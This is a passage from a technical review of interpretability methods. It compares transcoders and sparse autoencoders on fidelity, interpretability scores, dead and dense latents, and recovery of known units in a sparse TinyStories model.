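| Gemma 2 2B | 19% | 74% | 4.1 points | 3.8 points |

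The transcoder's lead is smallest on Gemma, where it should be largest if poor fit had lowered the SAEs' scores. This comparison is rough because the three models differ in much besides the fit of their SAEs. The variance figures are also reported without k or width, so they may not be for exactly the same dictionaries that were scored.

The SAEs' fuzzing scores rise as their fit gets worse, from 74.6 on Pythia-160M to 77.2 on Llama and 80.5 on Gemma. Perhaps the Gemma SAE captured only the part of the output that is easiest to interpret. If so, a better SAE might score lower, which would widen the transcoder's lead. However, Ye and colleagues found nearly equal automated scores for two Gemma Scope dictionaries, although the SAE had the better fit. The transcoder's four-point lead is small enough that retraining the SAE could plausibly erase or double it.

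The same transcoder did better in the blind ratings, and a badly fitted SAE can't be the explanation there.

Pythia-160M gives a cleaner test, because Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose trained plain transcoders for it too. Averaged over six layers, the SAEs explained 85% of the variance and the plain transcoders 84%, and the transcoder did not explain more at any layer. Yet the plain transcoders scored much higher on both automated measures. The SAEs may still have been less well tuned, since they have the easier task and perhaps should have explained more of the variance than they did. But poor reconstruction by the SAEs clearly doesn't account for the transcoders' higher scores on this model.

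### Readable or faithful

The plain transcoder scored higher but also increased the loss more. These are the increases for Pythia-160M, as a percentage of the original model's loss.

| | MLP-output SAE | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| k = 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose conclude that transcoders preserve more of the model's behaviour than SAEs and have more interpretable latents. Only the results for skip transcoders support both conclusions. The plain transcoder has more interpretable latents than the SAE but preserves less of the model's behaviour.

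Reducing k from 64 to 32 raised the SAE's loss increase by 0.31 percentage points and its fuzzing score by 2.8 points. If that trend continued, an SAE sparse enough to match the plain transcoder's 1.23% loss increase would gain another 1.2 points and reach about 75.8, compared with the transcoder's 85.4. On this estimate, comparing the two at equal loss instead of equal L0 would remove only about a tenth of the transcoder's lead.

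The k = 64 transcoder damaged the model more than the k = 32 version, although doubling the number of active latents should reduce the damage, as it did for the other two methods. Something probably went wrong in that training run, so 1.46% is not a good estimate of what plain transcoders can do. The run is also an accidental test of how much a bad fit harms readability. This transcoder still scored 83.7 on fuzzing, only 1.7 points below the k = 32 version and 11.9 above the SAE with the same k.

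### What a skip path does to the comparison

The skip transcoder's low loss increase is weak evidence about its latents, because L0 counts only active latents and not what passes through W_skip. On Pythia-160M, W_skip holds only about 1% of the dictionary's weights, but 768 numbers pass through it while 32 latents fire.

An SAE can't have the same direct path from input to output, because training could set W_skip to the identity matrix, and the SAE would then copy its input perfectly without using any latents.

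This makes the Gemma figures especially hard to interpret. The skip transcoders explained 74% of the variance on average, but Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose don't report how much the linear path explained by itself. If the best linear map alone explained 65%, for example, the latents would add only 9 points, less than half of what the SAE's latents explained. The researchers suggest that future work compare the skip path with a linear approximation of the MLP.

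Variance explained and loss increase can also rank dictionaries differently. The Gemma SAEs left about four fifths of the variance unexplained, but they raised the model's loss by only 1.60%, compared with 0.53% for skip transcoders. Lieberum and colleagues note that one MLP usually contributes a small part of the residual stream, so a large error in its output can be a small error in the input to later layers.

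Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced MLPs with their own most active neurons and found that the ranking against transcoders depended on the measure. In Gemma 3 4B, the neurons alone reconstructed the MLP output worse than always predicting its average would. With the trained linear correction, they disturbed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, though their reconstruction error remained much higher. The comparison favored the neurons, because the researchers trained the correction partly on the model's predictions, while transcoders normally train on reconstruction error alone. Even so, a transcoder that beats an SAE on one of these measures may lose on the other.

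### A matched comparison in an image generator

*DifFRACT* avoids the skip path and most of the other mismatches. It studies FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that processes image patches and prompt tokens in two separate streams. The researchers trained three transcoders and three MLP-output SAEs for each stream at each of three blocks (early, middle and late), 36 dictionaries in all. Every dictionary had 49,152 latents and an L1 penalty, and the transcoders differed from the SAEs only in their input. At matched L0, the transcoders' error was about the same as the SAEs' or modestly lower in all six combinations of block and stream.

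The text half of this result is weaker than it sounds. The generator pads every prompt to 512 tokens, so most of the activations used to train the text dictionaries came from padding rather than words.

Another experiment in the same study suggests how sensitive such comparisons are to dictionary design. The generator works in several denoising steps, and each dictionary receives the current step as an extra input. When the researchers retrained some transcoders without this input, the image results hardly changed. In the text stream, the error roughly doubled at the early block, and the middle block needed 109 active latents instead of 23 to reach the same error. This input thus mattered far more than the choice between an SAE and a transcoder. The researchers tested removing it only from transcoders, and the SAEs in the comparison also received it.

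Korznikov and colleagues used identical settings for the transcoder and the SAE on the model with known units, but it is again unclear whether the two were equally well trained. The reconstruction error was 0.010 for the transcoder and 0.038 for the SAE.

Neither transcoders nor SAEs consistently have higher fidelity. Transcoders trained with an L1 penalty matched or beat SAEs in Dunefsky and colleagues' language models and in FLUX. SAEs did better than plain transcoders with TopK on Pythia-160M and with JumpReLU on Gemma. This fits the idea that newer sparsity methods help SAEs more, but Korznikov and colleagues' transcoder beat the SAE with TopK. Gating can't be the only reason SAEs did better, because Pythia's MLPs aren't gated.

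*DifFRACT* doesn't test whether the matched transcoders are easier to interpret than the SAEs. Its appendix on the meaning of latents compares transcoder latents across the three blocks and includes no SAE latents. At the middle block, for example, it shows image latents for hands gripping objects, cat eyes, and reflections in water or glass. The SAEs for those blocks might have equally clear latents. Since the researchers have already trained both kinds of dictionary, they could shuffle the latents together and have people label them without knowing which kind each came from, with little extra work.

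### A design that would settle it

In a decisive test, researchers would train a plain transcoder, an MLP-output SAE and an MLP-input SAE on the same MLP layer of an ordinary language model, with the same text and width. They would give each method the same number of runs to tune its learning rate and other settings, and would choose those settings by that method's validation error before scoring any latents. They would then train final versions with several random seeds at several values of k.

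Plotting interpretability against L0 and, separately, against the loss increase would show whether one type of dictionary remains more interpretable when the dictionaries are matched on each measure. The MLP-input SAE has a different reconstruction target, so it would appear only in the plot against L0.

Scoring copies of the SAE saved during training would directly measure how much its fuzzing score depends on its fit. If, for example, its variance explained rose from 60% to 85% over the second half of training while its fuzzing score rose from 73 to 75, better fit would be very unlikely to close a ten-point gap. But if the score was still rising steeply at the end, the gap might just reflect too little training.

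A fair test of the skip transcoder needs an SAE that is also supplemented by a linear map from the MLP's input. One way to build this is to find the best linear prediction of the MLP's output from its input, subtract it from the output, and train the SAE on the remainder. Adding the prediction back gives a full reconstruction whose linear part uses no latents, as in a skip transcoder.

The training objectives should match as well. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares transcoders with VPD, a method that breaks up a model's weights instead of its activations. At first, VPD had the better trade-off between loss and sparsity on every sparsity measure tried. It no longer had a clear lead once the methods were trained on matched objectives, although the transcoders tended to overfit to whichever objective they were trained on. SAEs and transcoders should therefore be trained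 on the same error measure, and also compared on one that neither was trained on.

None of this would take much time or money on a small model. Dunefsky and colleagues' runs on GPT2-small took about half an hour each. At that training length, twenty search runs and twelve final runs for each of the three methods would take about 48 hours on one GPU. Scoring 500 latents from each of the 36 final dictionaries would cost a little over $100 at the price Paulo, Mallen and colleagues estimated for detection.

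## Dead, rare and dense latents

Two dictionaries with the same width and L0 can differ greatly in how often their individual latents fire. A latent's firing frequency, or density, is the share of sampled tokens on which its activation is above zero. TopK fixes the average density at k divided by the width. With k = 32 and 32,768 latents, the average latent fires on about one token in a thousand, but some may fire on a third of all tokens and others on none. Latents at either extreme can distort interpretability scores.

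### What counts as dead

Researchers usually call a latent dead if it never fires on some sample of text, but the sample size varies a lot. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted live transcoder latents on about 200,000 tokens in one experiment and 2 million in another. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose collected activations over 10 million tokens. The table gives the chance that a latent never fires on a sample of each size, if its firings are independent.

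| Latent fires once per | 200,000 tokens | 2 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 14% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 1 million tokens | 82% | 14% | about 0% |
| 10 million tokens | 98% | 82% | 37% |

A latent that fires once per million tokens would probably look dead on the smallest sample and almost certainly look alive on the largest. But even the largest sample would contain only about ten passages where it fires, far fewer than the 90 that Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose used to explain and test each latent. Real firings also come in clusters, so a sample is more likely to miss a latent than the table suggests. For example, a latent for Hebrew fires many times in one Hebrew document and nowhere else.

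During training, researchers usually count a latent as dead if it hasn't fired within a set window of recent steps. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on synthetic data, found that some latents that were dead by this rule still fired occasionally, at intervals longer than the window. There is therefore no sharp line between dead latents and very rare ones. The latents that fired at these long intervals were more common at low L0.

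### Why latents die

A latent that doesn't fire contributes nothing to the output, so its encoder vector gets no gradient and the latent tends to stay inactive. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a latent may not fire. Its value before the nonlinearity may be negative on every token, so ReLU always sets it to zero, or the value may be positive but never among the k largest.

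They trace many of these deaths to the average activation, μ. Before training, when the biases are zero, a latent with encoder vector w receives

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first term is the same for every token. If it is very negative, no token can make the latent fire. If it is very positive, the latent fires on almost everything, so dead and dense latents can have the same cause. The size of the problem depends on γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. The expected share of latents that ReLU silences from the start is

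Φ(−C/γ), where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and N is the number of tokens tested. With N = 100,000, C is about 4.26. The share is then about 0.001% for γ = 1 and 20% for γ = 5, and it approaches 50% as γ grows. Testing on a million tokens instead lowers the share for γ = 5 to 17%, so it depends on the sample size even in theory. TopK leaves even more latents inactive, because at high γ it selects the same k latents on every token.

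Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents silenced by ReLU and 0.89 with the share silenced by TopK. The worst cases were mostly models of proteins and images. Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead latents for every language model they tried. If a language model's dictionary has many dead latents, the training settings are therefore an obvious thing to check, since a high learning rate or a strong sparsity penalty can also kill latents during training. However, Simon and colleagues focused on the residual stream, and an MLP's input and output may have different averages.

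An SAE can subtract a bias from its input and add the same bias back to its output, because both are the same kind of vector. Setting that bias to the average activation before training removes the constant term from the input. A transcoder's input and output have different averages, so it needs a separate correction for its input. Without one, it may start with more dead latents than an SAE would, for reasons that have little to do with concepts. Simon and colleagues suggest that centring the input may help transcoders, but they tested it only on SAEs.

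The most common remedy for dead latents is an auxiliary loss. At each training step, it takes the dead latents with the largest values before the nonlinearity and trains them to reconstruct the error that the live latents leave. *Cross-Layer TopK* uses a version of this for transcoders. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, trained SAEs with 9,216 latents on text embeddings from Google's Gemini. At k = 64, 29% of the latents were dead without the auxiliary loss and 0.4% with it. Raising k to 256 reduced the share to 4% without the auxiliary loss. A dictionary's dead-latent rate can therefore depend more on how it was trained than on whether it is an SAE or a transcoder.

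### Are dense latents artefacts?

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) defines a dense latent as one that fires on more than 10% of tokens. Passages that activate a dense latent tend to look like ordinary text, which makes the latent hard to describe.

Some dense latents may also mean different things in different documents. Sun and colleagues found pairs in Gemma 2 2B that point in nearly opposite directions, and the active latent in a pair switches when the topic changes. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model along each direction and had a language model judge which latent's examples the new text resembled. For the pairs with the clearest effects, the judge was undecided in about 2 to 5% of cases when the examples came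 from the same document, and in 53 to 80% when they came from elsewhere. An explanation based on passages from many documents would miss these document-specific meanings.

One good reason to suspect that dense latents are artefacts is that an SAE can lower its error by learning the k directions in which activations vary most and using them on every token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that SAEs of GPT-2 small approached this solution from about k = 256, and especially at k = 512, where the latents seemed noticeably less interpretable. But those values are well above the 32 to 128 active latents in the main comparison of SAEs with transcoders, and dense latents appear at lower L0 too.

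Sun and colleagues tested whether training creates dense latents. They took an SAE from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, deleted the directions spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. Deleting the directions of the same number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, and training for longer did not reduce the number of dense latents. They also identified roles for some dense latents, such as tracking the position in a sentence or paragraph, regulating how uncertain the model's prediction is, and promoting words that begin with a particular letter.

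The retraining test is good evidence that the activations contain dense signals, but weaker evidence that each dense latent represents a concept, because a few high-variance directions with no clear meaning would give the same result. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents and think some are noisy mixtures of sparser concepts.

All of this concerns residual SAEs. A transcoder doesn't need latents for dense signals that don't affect the MLP's output, so it could have fewer dense latents than a residual or MLP-input SAE. It could also have fewer than an MLP-output SAE if it uses separate latents for different causes of the same output.

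### The comparison on Pythia-160M

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose plotted the density of latents in MLP-output SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders. The plots must come from Pythia-160M, the only model on which they trained plain transcoders. According to the caption, both kinds of transcoder had fewer high-density latents than the SAEs and more low-density ones. In the main text, however, they report no significant differences in density and take this as a sign that SAEs and skip transcoders are mechanistically similar.

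Both statements can be true if the shift is visible but small. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose give no counts of dense or rare latents and no statistical test. With at least 32,768 latents per dictionary, even a slight shift would probably be statistically significant, so by "significant" they probably mean large. The plots are therefore evidence of the direction of the difference, but establishing its size would require counts of latents above and below stated thresholds.

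This difference fits the idea that transcoders split latents by cause, because narrower latents fire less often. It could also come from training, which included no auxiliary loss to revive latents that had stopped firing. The transcoders may therefore have lost more latents for reasons unrelated to their target.

According to the caption, plain and skip transcoders are also similar in density, so the skip path apparently didn't reduce the number of dense latents on this model. This is consistent with its small effect on interpretability scores.

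### A penalty on dense latents

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose thought that the extra rare latents were not a problem, because methods for dealing with them already existed, but they knew of none for dense latents. Later in 2025, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues described one in *Gemma Scope 2*, their paper on a public collection of SAEs and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models. The usual L0 penalty treats every firing the same, whichever latent it comes from, and they added a second penalty on latents that fire frequently. JumpReLU makes this fairly easy, because a latent's firing frequency is its average contribution to L0 over a batch, and training already uses an approximate gradient for L0.

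An aggressive version of the penalty eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. In the collection's technical paper, McDougall and colleagues show frequency distributions for residual SAEs, measured on about 51 million tokens, but not for transcoders. They also don't report the share of dead latents for either kind, so we can't tell from the paper which kind has more.

If Sun and colleagues are right that the activations contain dense signals, a dictionary trained with the penalty on dense latents has to represent those signals with several rarer latents or leave them in its error. A shortage of dense latents in a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder would therefore be evidence about the penalty, and comparing its count of dense latents with that of an older SAE trained without the penalty would be misleading.

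### Live latents in released transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how many latents in several public sets of transcoders fired at least once on web text, using a layer about two thirds of the way through each model.

| Transcoders | Width | L0 | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, lower L0 (Gemma 3 1B to 27B) | 262k | 41–47 | 63–74% |
| Gemma Scope 2, higher L0 (Gemma 3 1B and 4B) | 262k | 148–154 | 76–81% |
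| Qwen 3 set (1.7B to 14B) | 164k | 19–56 | 85–99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B set | 32k and 131k | 52–53 | 97–99% |
| Llama 3.2 1B skip transcoder | 131k | 32 | 96% |

L0 and width explain part of the variation in the share of live latents, since a higher L0 or a smaller width makes the average latent fire more often. For the two Gemma models with both L0 settings, the higher L0 goes with more live latents. But L0 and width can't explain all of the variation. The Gemma 3 4B transcoder with the lower L0 has 47 of its 262,000 latents active per token, a higher proportion than the 19 of 164,000 in the Qwen 3 1.7B transcoder, yet 67% of its latents are live, compared with 85% in the Qwen transcoder. Some of the silent Gemma latents may respond to kinds of text that were scarce in the sample.

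In a controlled experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski showed how much the training recipe matters. They trained transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with two codebases, using the same source of training text, and counted the latents that fired on about 200,000 tokens.

| Recipe | Live latents of 262k | Live latents of 1M |
|---|---|---|
| Codebase A, TopK, k = 64 | 259k (99%) | 895k (85%) |
| Codebase A, TopK, k = 32 | 247k (94%) | 754k (72%) |
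| Codebase B, JumpReLU, L0 about 30 | 202k (77%) | 262k (25%) |
| Codebase B, TopK, k = 64 | 83k (32%) | 111k (11%) |

At a width of 262k, with the same k and sparsity method, 99% of latents were live in one codebase and 32% in the other. TopK produced the most live latents in codebase A and the fewest in codebase B, so the choice between TopK and JumpReLU doesn't explain the pattern. These differences are larger than any between the released sets.

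The researchers suspect that latents die because their encoder vectors start too short. Codebase A starts all encoder vectors at a length of about 0.58, whatever the dictionary width. Codebase B starts them at about 0.1 for 262k latents and even shorter for wider dictionaries, which could leave many latents dead when combined with a sparsity penalty. But the codebases also use different learning rates, and codebase A starts training with more latents active per token and gradually reduces the number. A JumpReLU run in codebase B with the longer initial vectors still had some dead latents, so initial length is probably not the only cause.

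In the widest dictionaries, many of the latents that never fire may be rare rather than dead, because with a million latents and k = 32, the average latent fires only about six times in 200,000 tokens. In a separate experiment on 2 million tokens, initializing the encoder vectors to the directions that the MLP's own neurons respond to also substantially reduced the number of dead latents when k was below 64.

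No study appears to report dead-latent rates for both SAEs and transcoders trained with the same recipe. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two MLP-output SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, with 262,144 latents, k = 64 and settings similar to their transcoders', but they don't report the share of live latents. Running those SAEs on the same 200,000 tokens would give that share.

### How frequency can bias the scores

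Average scores ignore dead latents, so a dictionary with a higher average can contain fewer interpretable latents. Suppose two dictionaries each have 32,768 latents. The first has 30,000 live latents, of which 60% are easy to interpret, and the second has 20,000, of which 75% are. The second has the higher average, but it contains only 15,000 interpretable latents, while the first contains 18,000. Similarly, in O'Neill and colleagues' comparison of encoders, the encoder with the highest median score also had the most dead latents.

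Counting the concepts that a whole dictionary captures avoids this problem. Simon and colleagues did this for SAEs of a protein model, using 187 known biological concepts. An SAE with 2,048 latents and a centred input captured 100 of them, while one with 8,192 latents and no centring captured 73. The larger SAE lost many of its latents to the constant term and had far fewer useful latents than its width suggests.

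How often a live latent fires may also affect its score. McDougall and colleagues found that in residual SAEs for Gemma 3 1B, latents that fire more often score slightly lower on an automated interpretability test. A rare latent may respond to one specific phrase, which is easy to describe and to tell apart from random text. If a transcoder's latents fire less often than an SAE's, that could partly explain the transcoder's higher score.

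Transcoders scored more than ten points higher than SAEs on fuzzing for Pythia-160M, and dense latents alone can't explain that gap. With 32 latents active per token, at most 320 can fire on 10% of tokens or more, which is about 1% of a dictionary of 32,768. Even if all 320 scored at the chance level of 50 and the rest averaged 75, the dense latents would lower the mean by only a quarter of a point. If half the SAE's latents were dead and left out of the average, the effect would be half a point.

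Weighting latents by how often they fire would change this completely, because 100 latents that each fire on 10% of tokens account for an average of 10 of the 32 latents active on each token. It would also give more weight to neuron features, which on average fire over ten times as often as other transcoder latents.

Differences in frequency among less extreme latents are harder to rule out. Researchers could group the latents of both dictionaries into bands of similar frequency and compare scores within each band. If the transcoder's lead shrank a lot, frequency would account for much of it. But this comparison could also hide a real advantage if the transcoder's latents are rarer because each responds to a single cause, since that narrowness also makes them easy to interpret.

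## A controlled test on a model with known units

Researchers have no list of an ordinary language model's real units, so they can't check whether a dictionary has found them. A latent can pass every readability test and still match nothing in the model. Some researchers get such a list by constructing synthetic activations as sums of known directions, or by training a small network on a task they can solve by hand, but neither approach involves ordinary prose. Korznikov and colleagues instead trained a small language model whose neurons are sparse enough to serve as the known units, then measured how well a transcoder and an MLP-output SAE could recover them.

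### A language model with readable neurons

The model has five layers and a residual stream of width 256, and it learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Each MLP computes

MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

so only the K most active neurons contribute to the output on any token. Row i of V_in is neuron i's key, the input pattern that makes it fire. Column i of V_out is its value, the vector it writes. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models of different widths and sparsities, and chose one with 8,192 neurons per layer and K = 8. By their estimate, an MLP has to be only about 2.3 times as wide to make up for cutting K from 64 to 8.

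To check that the neurons were interpretable, they had GPT-4o-mini describe 100 random neurons from the examples that activated each one most strongly. It then used each description to predict which of 20 new passages activated the neuron, when half of them did.

| Model | Mean accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Dense model of equal width | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
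| Dense model of equal loss | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Guessing | 0.500 | |

Most of the gain therefore comes from sparsity rather than width. One neuron in layer 2 fires on the moral of a story, as in "learned a hard lesson". Weak activations can be less consistent. A neuron in layer 3 fires on the colon or dash just before a surprise, but at a tenth of its peak strength it also fires on "that" in "One day she heard that". The test favoured passages with strong activations, so the 0.866 is probably a little too high.

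The neurons also matter to the model's predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. Keeping 11 neurons and zeroing all the others preserved about 95% of that probability, while zeroing those 11 cut it to a fifth. Zeroing 11 random neurons had almost no effect.

### Measuring recovery

Korznikov and colleagues trained both dictionaries on layer 2, with 8,192 latents and K = 8 to match the MLP itself. They scored recovery by mean-max cosine similarity (MMCS). For N true vectors u and a set of learned vectors r,

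MMCS = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(uᵢ, rⱼ)

A dictionary can learn the right vectors in any order, so the measure pairs each true vector with the closest learned vector. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture had used it for the same purpose in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022).

Suppose the true vectors are (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), and a dictionary learns (1,0,0) and (0.6,0.8,0). The true vectors' highest cosine similarities to a learned vector are 1 and 0.8, so the MMCS is 0.9. Now suppose the dictionary learns (0.71,0.71,0) and (0,0,1) instead. Both true vectors are closest to the first learned vector, so the MMCS is 0.71 even though the dictionary has merged the two units into one latent. *SynthSAEBench* uses a stricter measure that matches each learned vector to at most one true vector, which would give about 0.35 here.

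In the main run, the transcoder's output vectors scored 0.709 against the true values and the SAE's decoder vectors 0.465. Korznikov and colleagues then repeated the comparison with other sparsity settings, using three random seeds for each. One setting was Matryoshka training, which also requires smaller subsets of the dictionary to reconstruct the output alone.

| Setting | Normalised error, transcoder / SAE | Values, transcoder / SAE | Keys, transcoder |
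|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, K = 8 | 0.009 / 0.036 | 0.709 / 0.464 | 0.564 |
| TopK, K = 4 | 0.024 / 0.068 | 0.661 / 0.378 | 0.493 |
| TopK, K = 16 | 0.007 / 0.025 | 0.720 / 0.469 | 0.593 |
| BatchTopK, K = 8 | 0.010 / 0.045 | 0.701 / 0.411 | 0.564 |
| Matryoshka, K = 8 | 0.036 / 0.053 | 0.559 / 0.365 | 0.422 |

The transcoder scores higher in every comparison, and the similarities varied by no more than 0.0002 between seeds, so chance in training the dictionaries doesn't explain the difference. The keys column has no SAE figure because an MLP-output SAE doesn't receive the MLP's input. Korznikov and colleagues do report a score for the SAE's encoder (0.410 at K = 8), but they compare the encoder with the true values, so the score isn't directly comparable to the transcoder's 0.564.

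Random vectors would score well above zero, because the closest of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions to any given vector has a cosine of about 0.24. The transcoder's score exceeds this baseline by roughly twice as much as the sparse autoencoder's.

Quite different dictionaries could also produce these averages. A transcoder would score about 0.709 if each latent were an equal blend of two neurons at right angles, since 1/√2 is 0.707. It would get the same score by recovering 62% of the neurons perfectly and the rest no better than chance. The SAE's score would fit blends of four or five neurons, or perfect recovery of 30% with the rest at chance. A histogram of the best matches would help tell these cases apart. The difference matters for readability because a blend of two neurons could well be polysemantic.

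### A model that a transcoder can copy

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the transcoder's lead to its functional objective, but the sparse MLP also has the same mathematical form as a TopK transcoder. If the transcoder's encoder equals V_in, its decoder equals V_out and its biases are zero, it is identical to the MLP, so it has no error and recovers every unit. This isn't possible with a dense MLP, because far more of its neurons are active on a token than the transcoder's k permits. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) makes the stronger claim that transcoders with a finite number of latents always leave some error.

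The researchers anticipate this objection by showing that an exact match isn't necessary. With K = 4 or 16, or with BatchTopK or Matryoshka training, the transcoder no longer selects its latents as the MLP does, but it still does better than the sparse autoencoder. However, changing how many units can be active doesn't remove the resemblance between the transcoder and the layer. Each of the layer's 8,192 units still reads one direction, applies a ReLU and writes one direction, as a transcoder latent does.

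Results from ordinary models suggest that the resemblance matters, at least for the error. In *DifFRACT* and on Pythia-160M, plain transcoders fitted the MLP's output at best modestly better than SAEs did, whereas the gap in error here was nearly fourfold.

However, the transcoder didn't find the perfect copy that was available to it. Its error was about 1%, but its keys had an average similarity of only 0.564 to the true ones. This may be partly because the MLP's inputs barely vary in some directions, so the components of a key in those directions hardly affect the output. A very low error did not guarantee that the transcoder had found the right units, even in a model that suits it this well.

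The units in Olah's absolute-value model also have the transcoder's form, but the transcoder recovered them cleanly only with a modified sparsity penalty that comes closer to counting active latents. With the standard L1 penalty, it tended to learn duplicates. The false latent it learned for a repeated point shows that the functional objective doesn't rule out unfaithful latents, contrary to what Korznikov and colleagues suggest. TinyStories is full of stock phrases such as "Once upon a time, there was a little", which a transcoder might memorise in the same way. MMCS would largely miss the resulting latents, because it ignores learned vectors that aren't the best match for any known unit.

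A second experiment in the same paper could be used to separate the effect of the objective from that of the shared form. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one in layer 2, with a normalised error of 0.078. Each dense neuron mixed many sparse ones, and about 150 sparse neurons made up 80% of its associations. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts after "own" and for time expressions after "upon", among others. Someone could train an SAE and a transcoder on this dense MLP and compare their latents with the original 8,192 sparse neurons. Those neurons would be only an approximate reference, but the transcoder could no longer match them by copying the neurons of the MLP it was trained on.

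### Why the SAE recovered so little

The SAE's simple encoder is one possible cause, given the amortisation gap that O'Neill and colleagues describe, but a synthetic test by an overlapping team casts some doubt on this. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time.

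If the active directions are random and equally strong, the interference reaching an encoder vector has a standard deviation of about √(number active / dimensions), relative to a true signal of 1. This is 0.45 in the synthetic test and 0.18 in the sparse language model, so the signal was harder to detect in the synthetic test. Even so, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the synthetic directions when all were equally common.

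When some directions were much rarer than others, recovery fell to 43%, and the SAE found almost only the common ones. The sparse model's neurons also differ a lot in frequency. Of those shown in the paper, one fires on 0.45% of tokens and another on 0.01%. Rare neurons may account for much of the SAE's poor score, though real neurons also fire in correlated groups, unlike the synthetic ones. Plotting each neuron's best match against its firing rate for both dictionaries would show whether the transcoder's advantage comes mainly from finding rare neurons.

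### Other tests with known features

Only one other test with planted features seems to include both kinds of dictionary, and its results rank them in the opposite order. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) planted 1,000 directions in 768 dimensions, each active 1% of the time, and trained dictionaries with 16,000 latents. They counted a direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with any encoder vector was above 0.95.

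| Dictionary | Recovered | Mean best match |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 84.9% | 0.983 |
| Transcoder | 23.6% | 0.838 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0% | 0.237 |
| ReLU SAE | 0% | 0.205 |

This is weak evidence against transcoders. The planted features combine linearly and there is no MLP, so a transcoder has no nonlinear computation to learn from. Tang and colleagues also don't state which activation function the transcoder used. It did clearly worse than the matching SAE if it used TopK, but far better if it used plain ReLU. The number of active latents also affects the results, since TopK SAEs recovered every direction at k = 32 but only 87% at k = 128.

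Their theory is stronger evidence against the claim that imitating a function forces a dictionary to find the true features. It considers features so rare that they almost always occur alone. In their approximation, a dictionary then has no error exactly when it maps each feature's input direction to the right output direction. When there are more latents than features, many dictionaries do this, including some whose latents line up with none of the true features. The result applies to both transcoders and SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues' experiment is evidence that training on a real MLP favours better solutions in practice, but the loss does not guarantee this.

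Board games provide known features in a trained network. In OthelloGPT, a transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello, researchers can check whether latents track what is on each square. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) compared eight types of SAE on this model at roughly equal L0, and their scores for reconstructing the board ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. If a transcoder were added, the result could depend heavily on which SAE it was compared with, because the SAE scores vary so widely. Knowing the board also doesn't identify the MLP's units, because a network can represent a square's contents without any one neuron computing them.

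### From recovered units to readable latents

Korznikov and colleagues scored how readable the model's neurons are, but did not score either dictionary's latents. Since the neurons are readable, latents that resemble them more closely probably are too. Running the same GPT-4o-mini test on 100 latents from each dictionary would check this directly.

The inference is much less certain for ordinary models. In the dense model with the same loss, the neurons scored only 0.605, so a transcoder that recovered them perfectly would have latents that are hard to read. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder latents in ordinary models are in fact near-copies of neurons. People want transcoders to find simpler units that the dense neurons jointly implement, but the sparse model can't show whether such units exist.

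The comparison also has no MLP-input SAE, so it can't separate the effect of the transcoder's target from that of its input. Because the keys are known, this would be easy to test by checking whether an MLP-input SAE's encoder matches them as well as the transcoder's does (0.564).

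## Evidence from weights and repeated training

In an ordinary language model, a dictionary can still be compared with the MLP's own neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how closely transcoder latents resemble those neurons. They also retrained transcoders from different random initial weights to see which latents reappeared. Both tests use only weights, so a latent can't pass them just by being easy to describe.

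### Latents that copy neurons

A strongly active gated neuron responds mainly to the sum of its two input vectors when its activation is positive, and to their difference when the activation is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign. Layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, where they did most of their experiments, has 10,240 neurons and so 20,480 units.

They call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder vector has a cosine similarity above a threshold, 0.6 for some results and 0.7 for others, with one of these input directions, and its decoder vector passes the same threshold with that neuron's output vector. Chance would not produce values this high, because the closest of 20,480 random directions in this model would have a cosine of only about 0.08. But a latent can pass the 0.7 threshold without being a copy of one neuron. An equal blend of two neurons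 whose vectors are at right angles would have a cosine of 0.707 with each. In most transcoders the latents that resemble neurons form a distinct cluster, and the best threshold for separating it from the rest varies between 0.6 and 0.9.

The table gives the median across 13 released transcoders at a threshold of 0.7, with the range in brackets. Results are averaged separately over the first and second half of each model's layers.

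| Neuron features as a share of | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
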